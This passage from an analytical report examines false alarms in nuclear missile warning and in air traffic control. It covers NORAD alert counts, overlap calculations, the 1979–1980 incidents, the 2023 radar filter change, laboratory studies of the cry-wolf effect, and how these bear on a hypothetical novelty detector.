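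The smaller count is better for a study of accidental war because it covers the cases that somebody thought might be dangerous. The larger count may be better for a study of alarm fatigue, since routine calls also interrupt the crew. Neither is a count of false alarms, because the possible threats included real launches. Even when intelligence had reported a missile test in advance, the crews followed the conference procedure as if they knew nothing about it.

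### Overlapping alarms

Two alarms at once are more worrying than two on different days, because each may seem to confirm the other. Linn Sennott, a mathematician at Illinois State University, worked on this problem in the 1980s. Sennott's calculation starts with the 1983 figure of 255 possible threats a year and an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve each one.

The alarms then take up 255 × 3.5 = 893 minutes a year, or 0.17% of the time. If they are independent of each other, each new alarm has a 0.17% chance of starting while an earlier one is still open. With *λ* alarms a year, each lasting an average of *d* years, the expected number of overlaps is

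overlaps per year = *λ* × *λd* = *λ*²*d*

which comes to 255 × 0.0017, or about 0.43 a year. That is one overlap every two years and four months.

The expected number of overlaps rises with the square of the alarm rate. At the 1977 rate of 43 possible threats a year, there would be one overlap in 81 years. Between 1977 and 1983, the number of alarms rose sixfold and the expected number of overlaps rose 35-fold. If a crew spent 3.5 minutes on each of the 3,154 false flags that one feed produces per year at an α of 0.1%, it would have 66 overlaps a year.

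Marsh did a similar calculation and got a far more reassuring answer. She objected that Sennott and a co-author had treated every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and she counted only the threat assessment conferences, at a rate of one a year. She calculated that two false alarms of an intercontinental missile attack would overlap for at least the three minutes needed to launch a counterstrike once in 19,467 years. For that to happen, the second alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first.

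The two results differ by a factor of more than 8,000, almost entirely because they count different things. Marsh is right that most of the 255 alarms were never close to being mistaken for an attack, and that a convincing pair would have to come from two different kinds of sensor and agree on where the missiles came from and where they would land. But she counted only alarms that had already passed one stage of human judgment, so her low rate depends on that judgment being as reliable when alarms overlap as when they don't.

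Both sums also assume that detections are independent, and the records give reasons to doubt this. In March 1980 four missiles were launched in the same exercise, and in June 1980 one chip produced false missile counts at several command posts. Shared causes like these would make detections overlap more often than the formula predicts. Such overlaps might still not appear in the official counts, because duty officers who received two odd detections within a minute would probably discuss them in one conference.

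### Why a crisis changes the sum

The second source that NORAD wanted before it believed a warning could be intelligence instead of a sensor. The *Appendix and Supplement* quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the other side's intentions. Positive signs from any two of them justified high confidence that an attack was under way.

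When relations are calm, the intelligence is negative, so ordinary false alarms can meet the standard only if the satellites and the radars are wrong at the same time. In a crisis the intelligence may already be positive. A false alarm from one kind of sensor then makes two out of three, and simultaneous false alarms from both make three out of three. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. A breakdown that coincided with a false alarm could therefore look like confirmation.

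US forces spent 30 days on heightened alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At the 1983 rate, a crisis of that length would produce about 21 possible threats, but only about a one in 28 chance that any of them would overlap. A single alarm that the crew can't resolve in time is therefore the more likely danger. Barrett and colleagues include this danger in their model by treating an unresolved display conference as a serious sign of attack during a crisis but not otherwise.

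For an apparent launch from a submarine against the United States, one estimate of the most likely time available for a decision is 3.25 minutes, if the country is prepared to launch on a warning from one kind of sensor. The average evaluation takes 3.5 minutes, which would be too long. The estimate for intercontinental missiles is 15 minutes or more, which would be enough for nearly all ordinary evaluations.

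The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how likely an alarm is to lead to a launch. Since no crisis has ever produced such an alarm at the highest level, Barrett and colleagues treat every probability of a decision to launch, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The peacetime rate of alarms also might not hold in a crisis, because both sides would be moving forces and changing their sensor settings, and the senators' report lists sensor changes among the causes of routine calls.

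### Complacency in 1979

The best-known complaint about habituation in this system came from Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy. A week after the false warning of a mass attack on November 9, 1979, he wrote in a memo that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) published the declassified memo.

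The remark is weak evidence of alarm fatigue. Shulman was arguing about how Washington should answer a worried message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and he thought the Pentagon's draft was insulting. He didn't describe a crew at work, and the complacency he had in mind may have been that of officials who dismissed the incident afterwards. It isn't clear that his superior saw the memo, because someone had crossed out the text. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, applies the word "complacency" to presidents and nuclear policy, which may be closer to what Shulman meant.

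The crews' behavior in June 1980 seems to be evidence against alarm fatigue. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The command post telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, and bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

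The fault returned on June 6. NORAD declared at once that it had no confidence in the displays, according to an official account published by the National Security Archive. The bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started their engines, as they had during the false alarm three days earlier, partly because the duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of an attack, however doubtful. Afterwards the command changed the rule so that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's messages with data coming directly from the sensors.

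Accounts of the November 1979 alarm appear to conflict. According to one official account, also published by the National Security Archive, it took less than six minutes to reach a firm judgment that a mass attack was spurious. This account appears to describe the November alarm. But another of the archive's publications reports that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". Unless the two refer to different events, they can't both be right. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought a false alarm very likely almost from the start, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

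Quick rejection of false data does not show whether crews would respond properly to a real attack. A crew that had stopped believing any alarm would also have rejected the data of June 1980, and faster. The cry-wolf effect would show up in the response to a real attack, and there has never been one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray data, and noted "an air of confusion" after the crews had decided that the June 3 data were false.

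The Soviet exercise of March 1980 is the closest thing to a test of alarm fatigue with real missiles. The missiles came from a site whose launches were familiar, during a half-year with 12 routine calls a day. The duty officers still noticed the one odd track and raised it to the next level. The president's emergency command aircraft began to taxi in the same minute that the conference started, and Odom was on the line a minute later. This is decent evidence that routine calls hadn't dulled the crew's response to an unusual one, but it is a single case.

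Odom's reactions don't show fatigue either. In 1978 he reported matter-of-factly on a seven-minute conference that NORAD had traced to a computer mistake. He called the one in October 1979 "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), and the one in June 1980 "eerie". But he heard only the calls that reached the White House, about two a year. The duty officers heard thousands, and nobody has published a comparable record of their reactions.

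From 1978 to 1980, six threat assessment conferences accompanied 297 conferences on possible threats. At that rate, about 13 should have accompanied the 659 conferences on possible threats in the next three years, but there were none. Officers may have become habituated and less willing to wake a general, but better procedure could equally explain the change. Marsh reports that by the time she wrote, NORAD's commander would probably stop and look for a fault if the sensor site couldn't confirm a launch. The looser criteria for calling a display conference may also have added weaker cases to the count. Fighter launches are similarly ambiguous. NORAD sent up 10 fighters in November 1979 and none in June 1980, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that NORAD had learned something.

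Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, is less reassured by the good outcomes. According to the archive's summary of his view, a false alarm that coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have led more nervous officials to launch bombers or worse. He also argues that defense officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes for organizational failures, and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. He is criticizing institutions that stop learning from false alarms, which can happen even if every operator stays alert.

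### The radar filters of 2023

Air-defense radars filter out most of what they detect. General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander in 2023, explained that settings called velocity gates remove slow-moving returns as "clutter". According to FlightGlobal, filters for size and altitude also help keep wildlife and clouds from setting off alerts. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, told PBS in *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm operators, so they filter out whatever doesn't fit the threats they expect.

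Those filters are poorly suited to balloons, which fly slowly and at high altitude. After a US fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina on February 4, 2023, VanHerck admitted that NORAD "did not detect" earlier ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Probing the gap*. The settings that screened out irrelevant returns for operators had probably helped hide the balloons.

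NORAD then loosened the filters. According to DefenseScoop, VanHerck said on February 12 that his command had adjusted some of the gates to see smaller objects better. He warned that a radar set to show everything from zero speed up to about 100 "would see a lot more information". The transcript of an April Senate Armed Services Committee (2023) hearing also records that the Defense Department had disclosed the change.

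Within days, NORAD detected three more objects, over Alaska on February 10, northern Canada on February 11 and Lake Huron on February 12, and US fighters shot them all down. The official reason, given in European Security & Defence's *Balloon incursions prompt NORAD to look at modernising* (2023), was that they flew lower than the Chinese balloon and so endangered civil aircraft. One may have been a hobby balloon launched by an Illinois club, according to Task & Purpose.

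Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, said the enhanced radar might "at least partly explain" the increase in detections. Glesby (2023), in *NORAD's Aerospace Warning Mission*, notes that President Biden repeated the point on February 16. If they were right, at least some of the increase came from the change in radar settings rather than from a rise in the number of objects. Similar objects had presumably been drifting over North America for years without anyone at NORAD seeing them.

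The response was the opposite of alarm fatigue. Commanders who had just been publicly embarrassed by a miss used fighters and missiles against three slow objects, at least one of which may have been harmless, in three days. But they were reacting to the first few detections of a new kind, in a week when the public was watching for balloons. Fatigue would take longer to develop. NORAD's crews would have had to work with the looser filters for months before anyone could tell whether they still checked each slow track as carefully.

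## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

Ignoring an alarm isn't always a mistake. An experiment can count how often people respond, but judging whether they respond well takes a standard that weighs the cost of a check against what it might save. The simplest standard is to check an alarm only if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the precision, *L* is the loss that a check would prevent if the alarm is correct, and *C* is the cost of checking.

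### When a flag is worth checking

Suppose checking a novelty flag takes five minutes of staff time and one unfamiliar input in five misleads the classifier. If nobody notices the error, command posts confer and bomber crews run to their aircraft over something harmless, which wastes 100 hours of staff time. On the 10-second feed, with a false flag rate α of 1%, precision is about 0.03%. Each check then takes five minutes but saves only 20 seconds of staff time on average, so a crew would be sensible to ignore these flags.

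If the detector scored only the roughly 8,000 events a year that earlier software had picked out, about 10% of its flags would be correct. The same five-minute check would then save two hours on average, so ignoring the flags would be a mistake.

This calculation is harder to apply to a real attack. The possible loss is so large that *p* × *L* exceeds five minutes of work at almost any precision, which seems to justify checking everything if the crew has time. If it doesn't, the crew has to weigh each check against what else the reviewer could be doing, such as tracking a missile. *L* also includes only the loss that the check itself would prevent, which is very little if a radar would expose the classifier's error a minute later anyway.

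Experimenters avoid these problems by scoring participants' decisions in points. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, gave two points for a correct decision and took away two for a wrong one. If *p* is the precision, the share of alarms that are true, responding to an alarm earned an average of 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 points, and ignoring it earned 2 − 4*p*. Participants could not tell the true alarms from the false ones, so the best policy was to respond to every alarm if precision was above 50% and to none if it was below.

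### All, some or none of the alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf* is the standard treatment of the cry-wolf effect. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They found the second threat less credible and showed weaker signs of fear. However, a crew can still respond correctly to an alarm that no longer frightens them.

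In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the precision of a warning, meaning the share of warnings that were true, and timed people's responses. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, people mostly responded at once when precision was at least 39%, but were clearly slower at 25%, the lowest level tested.

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested how people respond to alarms that are true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

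Probability matching is a poor strategy when people can't tell which alarms are true. If a share *p* of alarms are true and someone responds to the same share at random, they make the right decision with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². At a precision of 75%, that is 63%, compared with 75% for someone who responds every time. On the 10-second feed, with an α of 1%, a matcher would respond to about nine of the 31,545 flags each year and catch a real novelty about once in 390 years, which is practically the same as ignoring every flag.

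Manzey and colleagues found much less matching. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They calculated orders for supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the product. For each container, the students had five seconds to decide whether to send it back for rework. The alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only how often containers were faulty, so that the system's precision was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw a table of the system's true error rates.

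The average response rates looked like matching at precisions of 50% or less, but individual students behaved quite differently from one another. By the second session, for example, students responded on average to 16% of alarms when 10% were true. Of the 35 students who worked at these precisions, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. When precision was 70% or 90%, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly all.

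Students who responded to only some alarms tended to respond more often than if they had matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. They responded to 20% of alarms when 10% were true, 66% when half were true and 84% when 70% were true. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students compromised because they were reluctant to simply ignore alarms.

Nearly half of the students at the lower precisions showed an extreme cry-wolf effect. For those below 50%, this response also earned the most points. It left time for more supply orders too. But the scoring penalized a missed fault and a needless rework equally, which a real plant or warning center would not do.

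In the doctoral dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) objects that such a classification can hide changes of strategy over time. A person who followed every alarm at first and then stopped responding might be classified as responding to only some. The objection matters less here because Manzey and colleagues classified the students based on their second session, when they had already seen 200 containers.

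### What changes when people can check

Missile-warning crews can look at the sensor data behind an alarm. In three further experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants could similarly open an image that always gave the right answer, but they couldn't work on their orders while they looked at it.

| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
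| 1 | 56 | No way to check | Ignore |
| 2 | 80 | A check takes about 8 seconds | Check |
| 3 | 60 | A check takes about 14 seconds | Check |
| 4 | 60 | Checks allowed, with a third task added | Ignore |

In the second experiment the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms, even when 90% were false. In that condition the students made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% when 90% of alarms were true, because they often responded to the mostly true alarms without checking. Nearly doubling the time per check made little difference.

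Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking" and count it as a possible waste of effort, but the points scored in their experiments don't clearly support that. At a precision of 10%, about 42 containers in 100 set off an alarm, and about four of those were faulty. Checking all 42 instead of ignoring them turned four wrong decisions into right ones, which was worth about 17 points. Across the three lowest precisions, students who could check completed about 14 fewer orders per session than those in the first experiment, which lost them 21 points. The comparison is rough, since it averages over different conditions, but checking earned nearly as many points as it lost. At the feed's precision of 0.03%, 42 checks would earn an average of 0.05 points, so checking every alarm would clearly be a waste.

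The cry-wolf effect returned in the fourth experiment because participants had extra work, opening and closing valves in a set order to replace coolant. When only 10% of alarms were true, participants ignored most of them, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, participants still usually checked.

Conditions on a warning floor are more like the second experiment on a quiet night and more like the fourth during a raid. If the results carry over, a crew could check its flags carefully for years and then start ignoring them during a missile attack, and records of its peacetime checks would not reveal the problem.

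A meta-analysis in Schuler's dissertation also found that people checked alarms more when the alarms were less trustworthy, and that compliance without checking rose with precision. It covered experiments in which people did another task alongside the one with alarms. An earlier review by Bliss, described by both Schuler and Manzey and colleagues, found that at most 12% of participants responded to all or none of the alarms in studies where they could check them, compared with up to 52% where they couldn't. This may partly explain why the 1995 and 2014 experiments differed on how common matching is.

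### False alarms against misses

The psychologist Joachim Meyer proposed that false alarms reduce compliance, the willingness to act when an alarm sounds, while misses reduce reliance, the willingness to assume that all is well when it is silent.

The chemical plant experiments support him. In the first experiment, the three groups with the lowest precision, from 10% to 50%, all trusted the green light that meant a container was fine, reasonably, since it was right at least 86% of the time. False alarms had reduced their compliance but not their reliance. In the second experiment, the share of green lights that people checked rose from zero to about 40% when the light's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. The share rose only to about 9% in the fourth experiment, where the workload was heavier.

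This result is a problem for a novelty detector on the 10-second feed, because at an α of 1% almost all its flags are wrong, while its silence is almost always right. If Meyer is right, the crew would stop responding to the flags but keep trusting the silence.

Other experiments found that false alarms damage both kinds of trust. In 2006, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested pilots and students on simulated drone flights. In 2007, they and Jason McCarley tested students on a simulated aircraft flight. *Separation Management*, a 2012 report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration, converted the results to a common scale, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between average performance with and without the alarm, divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.5 is moderate, 0.8 is large, and a negative value means people did better without the alarm.

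| Experiment | Alarm's main error | Precision | Effect on two measures of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight, 2006 | False alarms | 67% | −0.78 and −0.42 |
| Drone flight, 2006 | Misses | 94% | −0.43 and −0.68 |
| Aircraft flight, 2007 | False alarms | 56% | −2.23 and −2.37 |
| Aircraft flight, 2007 | Misses | 100% | −1.01 and 0.37 |

In the drone experiment, false alarms and missed events did similar harm. In the aircraft experiment, false alarms did far more harm than misses, even though the alarm prone to false alarms and the one prone to misses were correct equally often overall. But the alarm prone to false alarms was an extreme case, since it went off for 80% of harmless events.

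Wickens and Colcombe came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. For one group of 12, the alarm missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms in 80 events. For another group of 12, it missed four and gave 16 false alarms. The second group responded up to a second more slowly under some conditions, a mild cry-wolf effect, but its tracking errors were 11% smaller and it was much better at distinguishing real conflicts from harmless traffic.

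Wickens and Colcombe think that the delay itself may have helped, because a conflict is easier to recognise once it has had time to develop. They say they cannot fully explain the size of the improvement. About 70% of the alarms in their second group were true, so they also warn that false alarms may do more harm in systems where real events are very rare.

### The 70% figure

Engineers often cite a rule that an automated aid does more harm than good if it is less than about 70% reliable. The rule comes from a 2007 review in which Wickens and Dixon compared people's performance with and without an imperfect aid in 16 studies. They scored each comparison by whether the aid helped significantly, made no significant difference or did significant harm, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to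 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with stricter rules and effect sizes instead of scores. They kept nine of the original studies and added three, for a total of 34 comparisons. Their line was

*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 65%. The confidence interval, from 39% to 72%, is so wide that the exact figure means little. Only two of the 12 studies found that the aid did any harm at all, and those were the drone and aircraft experiments in the table above, by one research group with similar tasks. Without them there would have been no crossing point to find.

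A more serious problem for early warning is that "reliability" here means the share of all decisions that the aid gets right, including every occasion when it correctly raises no flag. On the 10-second feed, a detector with an α of 1% is therefore 99% reliable, and the formula predicts a benefit of *d* = 2.4, which would be enormous, even though only one in 3,500 of its flags is correct. The formula predicts a slightly larger benefit, 2.47, for an unplugged detector, which is right about every familiar input because it never flags anything.

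Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with a tool that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. The tool scored above the whole confidence interval when they counted a large set of correct silences, and below it when they counted none. They also looked for a crossing point in terms of precision, which would be far more useful here, but found no reliable relationship between precision and benefit. The lowest precision in their data was 23%, about 800 times the feed's 0.03%, so a buyer can't use the 70% rule to judge whether a detector with such low precision would help or harm.

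### Targets that almost never appear

That 23% came from a visual search experiment by Mark St. John and Daniel Manes. Their aid helped a great deal (*d* = 1.84 and 1.02), although more than three-quarters of its flags were wrong. About one item in 11 must have been a target, calculated from the hit rate, false alarm rate and precision that Rein and colleagues list. Edward Hitchcock and colleagues used rarer signals in another detection task, about one in 21 by the same calculation. Their weaker aid found only 40% of the signals, and only 40% of its alarms were right, but it still helped moderately. An aid with low precision can evidently still be useful if people have to search for something uncommon and the aid narrows the search.

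Unfamiliar inputs on the feed are about 15,000 times rarer than Hitchcock's signals, and people who rarely find what they are looking for tend to give up sooner and miss more of it. In the best-known experiment on this, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

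This matters for a crew that does check its flags. The reviewer is searching a pile of flags for the few that are correct, so the precision is also how common the target is. At 0.03%, a real novelty would be about 35 times rarer in that pile than the tools were in Wolfe's hardest condition. The standard for checking should therefore include *s*, the chance that a reviewer recognises a real novelty when looking straight at it:

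*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

If *s* fell from 93% to 70%, as the volunteers' success rate did, each check would be worth a quarter less. That loss is small compared with the effect of low precision, but nobody knows how far *s* would fall at 0.03%. The chemical plant experiments did not test this, because the image that participants opened always gave a definite answer, which real sensor data on an unfamiliar rocket might not do.

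### Alarms that show how sure they are

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has several levels, such as amber for a possible danger and red for a probable one. Designers hope people will save their effort for the serious levels.

In theory, grading the flags could help on the 10-second feed. The table sorts the bell-curve detector's flags into three grades by the strictest threshold each novelty score passes. It assumes 10 unfamiliar inputs a year.

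| Grade | Passes the threshold for | False flags per year | Correct flags per year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | α = 1% only | 28,382 | 2.9 | 0.01% |
| Middle | α = 0.1% | 3,150 | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| High | α = one in a million | 3.2 | 0.3 | 10% |

A crew could check every high-grade flag with little effort. But only one real novelty every three years would get a high grade, and the rest would be among more than 30,000 other flags that a sensible crew might ignore.

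Experiments on whether people use graded alarms well have had mixed results. Robert Sorkin and colleagues ran the classic experiment in 1988, with a four-level alarm, about 8,000 trials and only six students. According to Schuler, the graded alarm worked better than an ordinary one only when the students' other task, tracking with a joystick, was difficult. In 2017, Fletcher and colleagues tested a graded alarm on a simulated radar task in which people had to pick out possible enemy submarines. The grades changed how readily people reported a target and where they looked, but didn't make them better at telling targets from other objects.

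Wickens and Colcombe also gave their student pilots a three-level alarm, in which the middle level marked near misses and narrow conflicts. They found no general benefit. When the alarm made equal numbers of both kinds of error, tracking errors were 7% larger with three levels than with two. But Rebecca Wiczorek and Manzey found that graded alarms improved decisions when people had no other information to check.

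*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested an aid that stated how certain it was of each judgment. Its sensitivity (*d′*), the number of standard deviations between its average scores for signals and non-signals, was 3, almost the same as the bell-curve detector's 2.9. People working with this fairly good aid still performed poorly. They gave its advice too little weight and combined it with their own judgment much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. A crew may therefore still make little use of a flag that comes with a certainty score.

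Telling people the precision outright may work better. In 2009, Wang and colleagues gave students an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. It was always right when it identified a friend, but "unknown" could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral. Students who knew how often "unknown" was correct relied on the aid more appropriately than those who didn't. But Schuler found that people given such information adjusted their behavior only slightly faster. A warning center would have trouble supplying the precision because it would have to know how many unfamiliar inputs to expect.

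### Students, short sessions and small stakes

Most participants in these experiments were students. The chemical plant sessions lasted about 13 minutes each, and participants received €7 plus a bonus of up to €15. They lost two points for each container they missed. Crews in a warning center do the job for years, and their worst mistake could start a war. Higher stakes might make crews more careful than students, but years of false flags could wear down habits that would survive a 13-minute session.

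Longer experiments have used more precise alarms. In 2016, Laura Barg-Walkow and Wendy Rogers followed people for two or four days as they ran a simulated warehouse with an aid that was 75% correct. Compliance and reliance both rose over the days. That counts against the idea that people inevitably tire of an imperfect aid, though people have good reason to keep using one that is right three times in four.

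Several experiments use military tasks. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006), for example, software looked for military targets in a drone simulator. But performing a military task does not give participants military training or experience. Wang's simulated combatants were students, and as of 2026 no known laboratory experiment has tested a serving missile-warning crew on alarms with a precision below 1%. A field study of air traffic controllers found no cry-wolf effect, so professionals may behave differently.

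Such an experiment would be difficult to run. If alarms came as often as in the chemical plant, about 40 in 13 minutes, and only 0.03% of them were true, a participant would need about 19 hours to encounter one true alarm. Researchers would need hundreds of these encounters to measure how often people respond to true alarms.

The existing results apply much better to a detector that scores only preselected events, because its precision would be about 10%, a level that Manzey and colleagues tested. But their student participants faced an alarm about every 20 seconds, while that detector would raise a flag about every four days. A crew would have plenty of time to check each flag, but would need more than a year to see as many as the students saw in half an hour.

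## Measurements from air traffic and process-plant control rooms

Air traffic controllers work for years with alarms that are often false, and computers record both the alarms and what the aircraft did next. Researchers can therefore look for the cry-wolf effect in professionals whose mistakes could kill people, rather than students who only lose points for theirs. Refineries and power stations also log their alarms, and engineers have used the logs to judge how many alarms one person can handle.

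### Conflict alerts at five US centers

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may soon be closer together than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts from five US en route centers, which handle aircraft flying between airports. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the two aircraft ended up too close.

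False alerts made up 47% of the total in the conference paper and 45% of 495 alerts in the journal version, where the share ranged from 28% at one center to 58% at another. Controllers at the centers with the most false alerts did not miss more true alerts or respond to them later, as would be expected if false alerts had led them to ignore true ones. More alerts went unanswered at those centers, but there was no sign that the extra ones were true alerts. Controllers also often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared, so they were evidently finding conflicts by themselves.

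This study is the best direct evidence on the cry-wolf effect among professionals, but it has weaknesses. With only five centers, a correlation between false alerts and missed alerts would have to exceed 0.88 to reach the usual level of significance, so a fairly strong effect could go undetected. The researchers also counted a response only if an aircraft changed its path, so a controller who warned both pilots but left them on course would have counted as not responding.

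The result conflicts less with the laboratory findings than it seems to. At these centers, between 42% and 72% of alerts were true. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, volunteers were clearly slower only at a precision of 25%, so their results would predict little or no cry-wolf effect at any of the five centers. A novelty detector on the 10-second feed would have a precision of 0.03% at a false flag rate α of 1%, far below the range of both studies.

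### Alerts that controllers did not need

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked for its own study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The resulting study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 minimum safe altitude warnings, which tell a controller that an aircraft is too close to the ground or an obstacle. Analysts listened to radio and telephone recordings from the five minutes before and after each alert. They counted any instruction, warning to a pilot or call to another controller that dealt with the danger.

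| Alert | Number examined | No response | No response, or already dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, en route | 231 | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict, near airports | 376 | 44% | 81% |
| Low altitude, en route | 46 | 91% | 97% |
| Low altitude, near airports | 132 | 61% | 87% |

The last column adds the cases in which the controller had acted before the alert. About two-thirds of the aircraft that received a response received it before the alert. For en route conflict alerts, that gives 62% plus two-thirds of the remaining 38%, or about 87%. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a conference paper on the same data, calls only the alerts with no response unnecessary. The 91% for low-altitude warnings is based on just 46 alerts, four of which got a response.

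All but one of these percentages are higher than the 45% in the journal study, partly because they count nuisance alerts, which include true alerts about conflicts where the controller has already told one of the pilots to turn. Allendoerfer and colleagues also chose mostly sectors and hours with unusually many alerts, so their sample doesn't represent an ordinary shift.

Their method can't detect alarm fatigue directly. They counted an alert as a nuisance if the controller did nothing and no harm followed, but a tired controller who ignored a real conflict without consequence would have produced the same record. They also checked a larger sample of 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 low-altitude warnings against the FAA's database of operational errors, and none had led to one. This is weak evidence, because by the rule of three, errors could still follow up to one conflict alert in about 520.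 In their busiest hours, the five en route centers averaged 220 conflict alerts an hour each, so that rate would mean an error at each center every two or three hours.

When controllers first acted after a conflict alert, they took a median of 78 seconds to warn a pilot and 88 seconds to give an instruction such as a turn. Allendoerfer and colleagues think the controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, though some of these delays might also look like fatigue. Their explanation is plausible because many of the flights were less dangerous than the alerts indicated. In the en route conflict alerts, 52% of the aircraft belonged to special groups, such as military and training flights, that had often arranged their paths with the controllers beforehand.

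They nevertheless warn that so many nuisance alerts desensitize controllers. Their evidence comes mainly from other fields, including a study in which anesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating-room alarms. They also compare the share of useful alerts with the 70% rule, but the comparison is invalid because that rule counts correct silences as well as correct alarms. Their most telling evidence comes from an accident investigation, which found that someone had muted the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. This shows how irritating the sound had become, but not whether the staff still watched the screen.

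### Worse false alert rates since then

Many false conflict alerts occur because the software has no data on what a pilot is about to do. Suppose two aircraft are flying toward the same point and one is due to turn away in 12 seconds. Software that extends their current paths will raise an alert even though the turn will prevent the conflict. A shorter look-ahead time would avoid some of these alerts but leave controllers less time to deal with real conflicts.

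In *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*, Tang tested a NASA prototype that also uses planned routes and altitude clearances. When Tang replayed full days of real traffic from two facilities near airports, 85% of the existing system's alerts were false, and the prototype avoided them. In simulations with human controllers, 8% of the prototype's alerts of a second kind, based on the full separation standard, were false. That rate isn't directly comparable to the 85% because both the test and the kind of alert were different. The prototype improved on the old system by using more information instead of a stricter threshold. A warning center could similarly give its novelty detector a schedule of announced launches, so that it wouldn't flag a new commercial rocket that lifts off on time.

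The false alert rate closest to the feed's comes from West Africa. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li had three experienced controllers review all 315 conflict alerts that one system recorded from January to November 2023. Only two were true, so 99.4% were false (the paper misprints this as 99.99%). In 229 cases, the system had mistaken one aircraft for two because radar and the aircraft's own broadcasts gave slightly different positions for it. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft at all. The remaining 55 false alerts involved two aircraft at a safe distance from each other. According to the paper, these occurred mostly because controllers had closed an aircraft's flight record before it left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload.

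Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. The false alerts increased workload according to 19 of them and reduced awareness of the traffic according to 10. Nineteen said they usually analyzed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they usually simply inhibited it. Diack and colleagues attribute this to the high frequency of the alerts, but 315 in 11 months is less than one a day. Low precision may be a better explanation. If so, making false flags rare wouldn't be enough to keep a crew's attention.

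The survey was small, relied on controllers' self-reports, and offered only two answers to the question about behavior. The sample had only two true alerts, far too few to show whether controllers would respond to one. No accident or incident followed any of the 315 alerts, but the controllers had other, more accurate alerts that warned them of conflicts earlier.

### Could a warning crew check a flag in the same way?

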